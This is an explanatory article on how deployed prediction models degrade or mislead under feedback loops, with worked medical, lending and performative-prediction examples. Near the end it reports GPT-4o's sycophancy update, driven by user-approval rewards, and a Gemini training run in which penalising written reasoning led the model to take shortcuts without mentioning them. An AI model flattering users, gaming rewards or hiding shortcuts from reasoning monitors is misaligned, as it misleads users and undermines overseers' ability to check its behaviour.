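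*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared these options on 1.35 million loans. Rahman and Tabassum built a model on loans made before 2010, then tracked how four policies performed on loans from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
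|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Act only when drift and errors pass set limits | 0.641 | 0.032 |

Recalibration brought the predicted rates closer to the actual rates but did not improve the ranking, as expected from the arithmetic of adjusting the odds. It also made performance vary more from year to year than leaving the model unchanged, probably because each adjustment fitted patterns peculiar to the previous year. Retraining improved both the predicted rates and the ranking. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the original model was trained on only two and a half years of loans.

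The last policy achieved over half of the improvement in AUC with one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. But Rahman and Tabassum chose its limits after seeing how different limits performed over the same nine years, which no lender could have done in 2010. They also assumed that each year's outcomes were known in time for the next year's update, although many loans take years to go bad, and the data leave out refused applicants.

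A model can also look repaired when it isn't. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a system that monitors an industrial plant's sensors for signs of an attack. The version trained on data from 2015 raised three or four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. Recalibration and retraining could each bring the false alarms under control, but the models then detected only two of six attacks. An operator who checked only the false alarm rate would have thought either repair had worked. The researchers concluded that the relationships among the sensors had changed and that retraining was the more reliable choice.

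### When ordinary correction works

A hospital that predicts how long patients will wait for a scan is well placed to keep its model up to date. It knows by evening how long each patient waited, and the forecast has little effect on the queue if staff only display it on a screen. If the forecasts start to come out ten minutes too short, the hospital can see this within days and adjust them, even without knowing the cause.

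This works because the outcomes arrive soon, cover every case and don't depend on the prediction. Lenders wait years for outcomes and never get them for the applicants they refuse. Hospitals learn sepsis outcomes within days for nearly every patient. But *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that clinicians act on a warning to prevent what it predicts. If they succeed, a correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

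## Predictions that change the outcome

A hospital can use a model to find the patients most likely to return soon after discharge, then send a nurse to visit them at home to prevent it. If the visits work, many of the model's warnings will turn out wrong because the hospital acted on them. This is outcome feedback, which the technical literature calls outcome performativity.

Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome less likely (a self-defeating prediction) or more likely (a self-fulfilling prediction). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because a model predicts default. The extra cost can then cause the default.

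### A warning that looks wrong and a prognosis that looks right

Suppose a model puts 100 patients in a high-risk group, with a 40% chance of readmission, and 100 in a low-risk group, with a 10% chance. The forecasts are exactly right until the hospital starts sending nurses to visit the high-risk group, which halves its readmissions.

| Group | Patients | Readmitted without visits | Readmitted with visits |
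|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Low risk | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 30 |

The visits keep 20 people out of hospital, but they make the model look worse. Its forecast for the high-risk group is now twice the observed rate, and its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups have become more alike. If the visits prevented every readmission in the high-risk group, the AUC would be 0.24, well below the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

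Of the 80 high-risk patients who stay out of hospital, 60 would have done so anyway and 20 do so because of the visits, but the records don't show which patients are which. The figures could be the same if the visits had no effect and the model had overestimated the risk. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that pausing the intervention would allow an unbiased test of the model. In this example, though, more patients would be readmitted during the pause.

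The opposite happens when doctors predict that an unconscious patient won't recover and withdraw life support because of that prediction. The patient dies, and the prediction looks correct. If doctors do this for 100 patients, the prediction will look correct every time, even if 30 of them would have recovered with further treatment.

This is harder to notice than the lender's problem with refused applicants. The lender can see that it has no outcomes for the loans it refused, whereas the hospital has a recorded outcome for every patient, so its data look complete.

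### A harmful policy with a better AUC

Withdrawing life support nearly always leads to death, but a much weaker effect can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

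The hypothetical example has no figures, so suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with radiotherapy and 30% without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so a model built on its records forecasts 70% survival for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones. The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast is above 60%.

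| Tumour | Patients | Survived when everyone had radiotherapy | Survive under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| All | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |

Under the new policy, 20 patients lose their chance of surviving six months. The patients who still get radiotherapy have its side effects without living longer.

Yet the model's AUC goes up. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, there is a quicker way to find the AUC than counting pairs. According to the proofs in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the AUC is then the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that were in the group with the worse forecast.

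| | Everyone treated | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors who had slow tumours | 70/120 = 58.3% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Deaths among patients with fast tumours | 50/80 = 62.5% | 70/100 = 70% |
| AUC (average of the two) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The hospital withheld radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it, which widened the gap in survival between the two groups from 20 percentage points to 40. The model ranks patients better because of this wider gap.

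The hospital could have cut overtreatment safely by doing the reverse and treating only fast-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60%, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. But the model predicted how long patients would live, and the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy would help them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate outcomes under each treatment. These need either large randomised trials or records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

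Some doctors treat patients with a poor prognosis less aggressively. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare such patients treatment that is expected to be futile. This is sensible if the treatment is futile, but a poor prognosis alone doesn't establish that.

The same thing could happen with less serious treatments. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital that gives intensive rehabilitation after knee replacements only to the patients predicted to recover best. The others get less physiotherapy and recover more slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, adds that Britain's National Health Service didn't use such models very widely in 2025. The tumour example therefore illustrates how a hospital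 could miss this kind of harm without establishing how often it happens.

### How to interpret a change in AUC

The tumour example illustrates a theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues, who prove that some models harm patients when put into use and still have an AUC as high as before or higher. They assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a tumour is fast-growing, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They also assume that the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one, and that the new policy treats only one of the two groups defined by that fact.

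The proof shows that the AUC can't fall if the hospital treats the group with the higher forecast and treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group. The policy is harmful if it takes away a treatment that was helping a group or gives a group one that harms it. Both conditions hold in the tumour example. Neither depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so even a very accurate model can cause this kind of harm.

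Simulations suggest that a policy can be harmful even when treatment effects aren't extreme. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatments helped on average. Some of these policies occurred even when the two groups responded to treatment in much the same way.

Under the theorem's assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC changes, that group's outcomes must have moved away from or towards the other group's. Someone who knows the old and new policies can therefore work out whether the change helped or hurt.

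| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the better prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with the worse prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with the worse prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

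The tumour example belongs in the first row. Patients with a poor prognosis lost their treatment and the gap between the groups widened, so those patients must have done worse. In the nurse-visit example, which belongs in the last row, high-risk patients gained a service and the gap narrowed, so they must have done better. A hospital that dropped the readmission model because of its lower AUC would lose those benefits. A low AUC after deployment can also mean that the model is poor, as with the Epic sepsis model, which used a faulty definition of sepsis.

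The table can give the wrong answer if its assumptions fail. Suppose that when the hospital restricts radiotherapy, the share of its patients with slow tumours also rises from 50% to 90%. Out of 100 patients, 63 of the 90 with slow tumours survive, as do 3 of the 10 with fast tumours. The AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.58, so a reader using the table would conclude that the policy is beneficial, although survival among patients with fast tumours has still fallen from 50% to 30%.

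Earlier policies are also rarely uniform, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others. If the new policy changes the treatment of both groups, one group may benefit while the other is harmed, and a single AUC can't separate the two effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to check for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation, but they don't recommend it for new models.

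A hospital with its own records can more simply compare each group's survival before and after the change. In the tumour example, this would show the drop from 50% to 30% directly. The comparison could still mislead if another treatment or the patients' general health changed at the same time, and a randomised trial would deal with that better.

### What calibration can and can't reveal

In the tumour example, the model forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 30% survive. A calibration check would detect this gap, so a hospital that checks calibration as well as the AUC has a chance of discovering the harm.

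A second theorem explains why. If a model is calibrated on the old records and its forecasts lead to different treatment for the two groups, it can stay calibrated only if each group's treatment either stays the same or makes no difference to the outcome. Calibration before deployment means each group's forecast equals its old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means the same forecast equals its new rate. If both hold, the policy hasn't changed either group's survival rate.

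van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This is too strong if the treatment has costs besides its effect on the predicted outcome. If the hospital used the model to give radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours, survival would stay at 70% and 50%, and the model would remain perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would avoid side effects. The theorem shows that the policy hasn't changed survival, which in this case is exactly what the hospital would want.

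The theorem is also less informative when a model uses many facts. If a change in treatment helps half of the patients whose forecast is 50% and harms the other half equally, the average stays at 50%, so the calibration check does not detect the change.

When a model loses calibration, the hospital still has to find out why. The readmission forecasts became too high because the visits prevented readmissions, and the survival forecasts became too high because the hospital had withdrawn a useful treatment. A change in the patients could produce either pattern even if the model had no effect on outcomes.

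Recalibrating the model, which is the usual repair, can then hide the harm. Suppose the hospital assumes its model is out of date and recalibrates it, so the forecast for fast tumours drops from 50% to 30%. The model now matches the observed rates perfectly and has an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 when everyone was treated. Survival among patients with fast tumours is still 20 percentage points lower than it could be. The new forecast also seems to justify the policy, since 30% is further below the hospital's 60% cutoff. Retraining on the new records would produce the same forecasts.

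### Past treatment in the pneumonia model

Outcome feedback can distort a model before anyone uses it, because past doctors also made predictions and acted on them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. On one set of records, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

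Another system in the project produced rules that people could read. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

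Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% die without it. A model built on records of patients who received intensive care gives them a 5% risk. If a hospital sends them home because of that forecast, 20% will die. Testing the model on held-back records wouldn't reveal the danger, because those patients also received intensive care. A calibration check after deployment would reveal it, but only after patients had died.

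The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to correct how it scored patients with asthma, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't easily see what else it had learned. It might have given pregnant women a low risk because they too had received aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had the same fault, because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

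Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model didn't have to be less accurate. Their method draws a separate graph of risk for each fact about a patient and for some pairs of facts. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died, its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than those of the other methods they tested. The asthma pattern was still there, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

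This is good evidence that a readable model helps experts find such errors, and weaker evidence that they can repair them accurately. Setting the weight for asthma to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but makes it treat asthma as harmless. Experts can make the weight positive instead, but if nearly every patient with asthma had intensive care, they can't estimate from the records how large it should be.

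### Evidence from withdrawing life support

Doctors face the same gap in their knowledge when they predict whether a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will recover. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, distinguish between two effects a poor prognosis can have when it leads doctors to withdraw life support. The prognosis causes an avoidable death if the patient would have recovered, but it affects only the timing and manner of a poor outcome if the patient had no chance of recovery. In the records, the prognosis looks correct in both cases.

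Mistaken optimism is easier to discover than mistaken pessimism. If doctors expect a patient to recover, they continue treatment and see whether the patient does. Testing a poor prognosis would also require continuing treatment, which risks the outcome they want to spare the patient, such as survival without ever regaining consciousness.

Decisions to withdraw life support account for many deaths in intensive care. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a Dutch study of traumatic brain injury, 71% of hospital deaths followed such a withdrawal.

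Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 (26%) regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had limited their care. If all 1,431 could have recovered with full treatment, the recovery rate would have been 86%. That is certainly too high, but the recorded outcomes alone can't show where between 26% and 86% the true rate lies.

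Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 deaths, in groups of three or four. Each expert estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All the experts on the case thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
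| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every patient for whom even one expert saw a 1% chance of recovery. The typical estimate was below 1%. Elmer and colleagues also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the experts recognised their potential for recovery. But the experts knew that the other patients had died, and they had learned their profession from the same kind of misleading record, so their estimates could be too pessimistic.

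Stronger evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn these patients' life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, at least partly because they expected severe brain damage. The researchers matched as many of these patients as they could with similar patients in South Korea and Italy whose treatment had continued. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities after six months.

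European guidelines list several signs of a poor outcome and advise doctors to look for at least two. Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients exactly on how many of these signs they had.

| Comparison | Matched pairs | Good outcomes after withdrawal | Good outcomes with continued treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, two or more signs | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy, two or more signs | 69 | 0 | 0 |
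| South Korea, all matched patients | 298 | 1 | 55 (18%) |
| Italy, all matched patients | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) |

The guideline's simple count of signs predicted poor outcomes well. None of the matched patients with two or more signs had a good outcome, even with continued treatment, and neither did any of the other 211 such patients in the Korean and Italian groups. Zero out of 413 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, but that is a small risk. Continued treatment also had a downside, since 15% of the matched Korean patients with two or more signs and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability.

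The danger was in withdrawing life support from patients with fewer than two signs. About half of the matched patients had two or more signs, and none of them recovered well. In the other half, about 37% in South Korea and 46% in Italy had a good outcome with continued treatment. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that about 85 to 88 of the 497 patients would have had a good outcome if doctors had continued treatment.

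That estimate assumes that the matched patients were alike. The doctors may have seen something at the bedside that the data left out, in which case their patients were sicker than the matches. The trials and the comparison groups also differed in the causes of cardiac arrest and possibly in treatment. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, including those whose life support continued, good outcomes were about equally common in the two settings, at 31% to 32%. This is somewhat reassuring, but 88 lost recoveries among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients would lower the overall rate by only about three percentage points, which other differences in care could easily offset.

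Mistakes in old prognoses can also make new tests look less accurate than they are. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that one established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve signals, wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 7.7% of patients who would do well. Suppose 1,000 patients would recover with continued treatment, but doctors withdraw life support from the 77 whom this test gets wrong. A perfect new test would predict recovery for all 1,000, but researchers would count 77 of those predictions as errors because those patients died.

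A machine learning model trained on the same records would have this problem too. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022) warns that as such models spread, past data could systematically guide care and create self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors have usually withdrawn life support from patients with a particular pattern on a brain scan, the model will predict a high risk of death for patients with that pattern, regardless of how many would have recovered.

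## Retraining on data the model has shaped

Retraining on newer records is the usual fix for a model that no longer fits the outcomes. It suits shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population. When the model itself caused the shift, retraining can undo the model's benefits.

Suppose a hospital sees 100 similar patients a year. Their risk of a complication is 40% without a preventive treatment and 10% with it. The hospital uses a model to predict each patient's risk and treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Every year it retrains the model on the previous year's records, which list each patient's condition and outcome but not whether they were treated.

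| Year | Forecast | Does the hospital treat? | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 40 |

Each new model fits last year's records perfectly, but its predictions for the coming year are off by 30 percentage points. The hospital averages 25 complications a year, compared with the 10 it would have had if it had kept the first model unchanged.

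Adding a column for treatment would fix the problem in this small example, because the hospital could then forecast the risk without treatment. But if the hospital keeps treating everyone above 30%, it will get no new evidence about that risk in this group unless it deliberately leaves some patients untreated.

Other loops settle down, sometimes on a harmful policy. Suppose 30% of coma patients with a certain brain scan would recover if treatment continued, and doctors withdraw life support when the forecast chance of recovery is below 10%. The first model, built on very few cases, happens to forecast 5%. Doctors withdraw life support, nobody recovers, and every later model forecasts 0%. If the first model had forecast 15%, doctors would have continued treatment, 30% would have recovered, and the next model would have been right. (Retraining would also lock in the radiotherapy policy in the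 tumour example.)

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. In its notation, *θ* stands for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a formula, and D(*θ*) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use. In the complication example, *θ* is a single forecast. D(40%) has 10 complications per 100 patients, and D(10%) has 40.

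The performative risk of a model is its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from D(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty (such as squared error) for a wrong forecast. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it fits the data its own use produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

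The table applies this to the complication example, using squared error and whole-percentage forecasts.

| Forecast | Does the hospital treat? | Complication rate | Performative risk | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 40% | 0.33 | 40% |
| 30% | No | 40% | 0.25 | 40% |
| 31% | Yes | 10% | 0.13 | 10% |
| 40% | Yes | 10% | 0.18 | 10% |

No forecast is stable. The optimal forecast is 31%, which is far too high for patients who get the treatment but just high enough to ensure that they get it. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar toy example in which the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

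The optimal forecast leads to good care in this example only because treated patients are easier to predict. In the coma example, a forecast of 0% is never wrong once doctors withdraw treatment in response, so its performative risk is 0. The correct forecast of 30%, with treatment continued, has a performative risk of 0.21. The 0% forecast is therefore both stable and optimal even though all the patients die, because performative risk measures only prediction error unless the loss function also includes deaths.

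### When repeated retraining converges

In symbols, retraining picks each new model *θ*ₜ₊₁ to minimise the average loss on D(*θ*ₜ), the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ε*, sensitivity | The most that the data can change when the model changes by one unit |
| *γ*, strong convexity | The least that the loss curves upward around its lowest point |
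| *β*, smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit |

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks whenever this factor is below 1. For a single forecast scored by squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so retraining converges if a one-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome rate by less than one point.

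Suppose the hospital drops its cutoff and instead increases preventive care as the forecast rises, so that the complication rate is 40% minus half the forecast and *ε* is 0.5. A forecast of 40% produces a rate of 20%, which becomes the next forecast. The following rates are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching 26.7%. If the rate were 40% minus the whole forecast, *ε* would be 1 and the forecasts would alternate between 40% and 0%. With the original cutoff, raising the forecast from 30% to 31% changes the rate by 30 points, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

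Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. It is hard to know whether a real workplace meets them. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a statistics blog post, Jessica points out that people may stop trusting an updated model if its predictions clash with what they expect, and go back to deciding by themselves. A small change in the model could then change the outcomes a lot.

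Convergence helps whoever maintains the model, but it is little evidence of how well patients fare. At the stable forecast of 26.7%, about 27 of every 100 patients have a complication. The forecast with the lowest performative risk, 32.5%, leads to about 24 complications per 100 patients because it overstates the danger and so prompts more care. The hospital should be asking how much preventive care is worth its cost, and it can't determine that from either figure.

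A further theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be, and the limit tightens as *ε* falls. In this example the limit is 50 percentage points, while the actual gap is about six. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and describe conditions under which a developer can search for the optimal model directly. But a hospital seldom knows D(*θ*) in advance, so it would have to learn about it by trying different models on patients.

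*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems, and can do so faster. But with a hard cutoff, pooling data this way can worsen outcomes. If the first hospital had pooled all its records, starting with 100 untreated patients, its forecasts would have run 40%, 25%, 30%, 32.5%, 28%, 30% and so on, approaching 30%. It would have treated patients in only one year out of three and averaged 30 complications a year, compared with 25 when it used only the latest records.

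Liley and colleagues, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), studied the same problem for risk scores that an organisation replaces from time to time. The old score prompts interventions that lower risk, so a new score fitted to the results underestimates the risk without those interventions. Once the new score replaces the old one, the interventions change and its forecasts are wrong. They show that repeated naive updating either settles on a score that predicts the risk after the interventions it prompts or alternates between two values. Neither generally gives the fewest bad outcomes.

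### False alarms that come true

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the harmful kind of loop with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts a death, doctors switch the patient to palliative care and the patient dies. The simulated hospital then retrains the model on these deaths. After each update, it resets the alarm threshold to keep the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model flags) at a chosen level, such as 20%.

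The true false positive rate kept rising anyway. In a simplified version of the loop, the hospital uses only its latest records and the model always ranks patients in the same order. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with treatment. The first model flags 180 of them, and all 180 die. The records now contain 720 survivors, and the hospital picks a threshold that flags 20% of these, or 144. But the new model also flags patients like the 180 who died, so it flags 324 (36%) of the next 900 patients who would survive with treatment.

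| Model | False positive rate in the hospital's records | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 36% |
| Third | 20% | 49% |

The AUC measured against patients' true prospects doesn't change, because the order of the patients never changes. In one simulation by Adam and colleagues, the AUC also held steady through 50 updates while the false positive rate climbed.

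A model built on records up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated every year on clean records, but better than one updated every year on records that its own predictions had altered. An earlier study had recommended refitting on only the past year's data to keep up with change, but this was one of the worst choices once there was a feedback loop. A hospital therefore needs to know why its data have changed before it chooses how to retrain.

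Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for ways to slow the decline. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to learn the false records of death in detail. Standard methods for preventing overfitting helped considerably, as did a stricter threshold, which reduced the number of errors that entered the records. Frequent updates did little extra damage if the hospital kept all its old data, but a lot if it discarded them.

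Finding the corrupted records was much harder. On a set of credit data, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tested identified the false outcomes better than chance. On the intensive care data, the best results came from retraining without any of the patients the model had flagged. This remedy is crude because it also excludes the patients who really were dying.

Both studies mostly assume the worst case, in which doctors always follow the model and every patient it wrongly flags dies. When Adam and colleagues assumed that doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment, the false positive rate generally rose more slowly. The simulations are good evidence that the loop can exist and that a stable AUC can hide it, but they don't reliably indicate how fast the loop would run in a real hospital.

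### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A model that works well can also distort the data used to retrain it. When a correct warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows a very sick patient with a good outcome, and a model trained on many such records may treat the danger signs as harmless. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston.

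Vaid and colleagues simulated three scenarios. In the first, a hospital uses a model that predicts death and retrains it on the resulting data. In the second, it uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new model to predict death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing some injuries also changes the records of who died. In the third, the hospital runs both models at once.

The table gives the specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Vaid and colleagues always set the threshold so that the model flags 90% of the patients with the outcome.

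| Scenario | No warnings acted on | 5% of correct warnings prevent the outcome | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, after one retraining | 0.44 | 0.27 | not given |
| Retrained model, average over all retrainings | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New model for death, after use of the kidney model | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

In the first row, false alarms rise from 56 to 73 for every 100 patients who would have survived, and the AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance dropped over the first one or two retrainings and then levelled off, so this loop also stabilised, but with a worse model.

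This loss is surprisingly large, given that only one correct warning in 20 saves anybody. Part of it may arise because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some of the patients whom the model called safe, and that 1% of those who would have survived died as a result. If 10% of patients die, as in the Boston records that Adam and colleagues used, then among 10,000 patients the warnings prevent about 45 deaths and the neglect causes about 40. Unexpected deaths among low-risk patients are particularly bad for specificity, because the hospital has to lower its threshold a long way to catch them. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect.

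The third scenario involves no retraining. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction is out of date. Each model made 23,053 predictions. Acting on 10% of the correct warnings invalidated 118 predictions of kidney injury and 141 of death, while acting on 75% invalidated 5,841 and 6,962. Vaid and colleagues counted any invalid prediction as a failure, even if it would still have been right, so these numbers probably overstate the problem. A simple remedy, in principle, is to run the models again whenever treatment changes.

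The journal version of the study came out in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the study's models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity in the first scenario and 8% to 15% in the second. In the third, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs. One gave the model information about which patients had already had a prediction acted on, and the other excluded those patients. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance. Both depend on a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and without one, a hospital might have to discard the data of every patient the model had ever flagged. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that people shouldn't conclude that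 predictive models are unreliable, only that they need regular maintenance. That is fair as long as the maintenance avoids the kind of retraining that harmed performance in the simulation.

### Loops outside medicine

All of these medical results come from simulations. Real records show that doctors withdrew life support from some cardiac arrest patients who would probably have recovered, but the next step, in which a hospital retrains a model on such records, is simulated.

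Malik's 2020 analysis of the Zestimate, which Adam and colleagues cite, provides some evidence from a system in use. The Zestimate is the property website Zillow's estimate of a home's value. Malik found that the model amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices when its estimates were too high. Plausibly, sellers ask for more and buyers agree to pay it because both have seen the estimate, and the sale price then becomes data for the next estimate. Malik used past data, so the result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

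On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

Developers train such models partly with reward signals, which are scores that training pushes the model to raise. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update.

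*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one.

The GPT-4o update resembles the medical loop in two ways. The ratings were reactions to the model's own replies, so the model had helped to produce its training data. The A/B tests also relied on users' reactions, much as a hospital might test a retrained model on records that the old model had altered. But the update didn't need repeated rounds of retraining to go wrong, because approval would have been a poor measure of whether a reply helped even the first time it was used.

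Correction was also much easier because users could see the flattery and complain about it, and OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company planned to change its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. A hospital can also go back to an earlier model, but it can't recover the outcomes patients would have had if the model hadn't influenced their care.

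The other case comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Before answering, many models write out their reasoning, which developers can check for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

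As in the medical loop, the attempted correction made the evidence look better than the model's behaviour actually was. Here the penalty changed what the model disclosed, whereas in the medical loop the predictions changed patients' outcomes. Google must have had some way to detect shortcuts besides the model's own account, because it reported how many went unmentioned. A hospital that retrains on its own records usually has no second source to compare them with.

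## How to measure errors the model hides

A hospital that wants a second source of evidence about its model usually has to create one by deliberately handling some cases differently. How it should do this depends on what is missing from its records, which may be how refused cases would have turned out, how patients would have fared without the model's warnings, or whether using the model helps.

### Outcomes of refused cases

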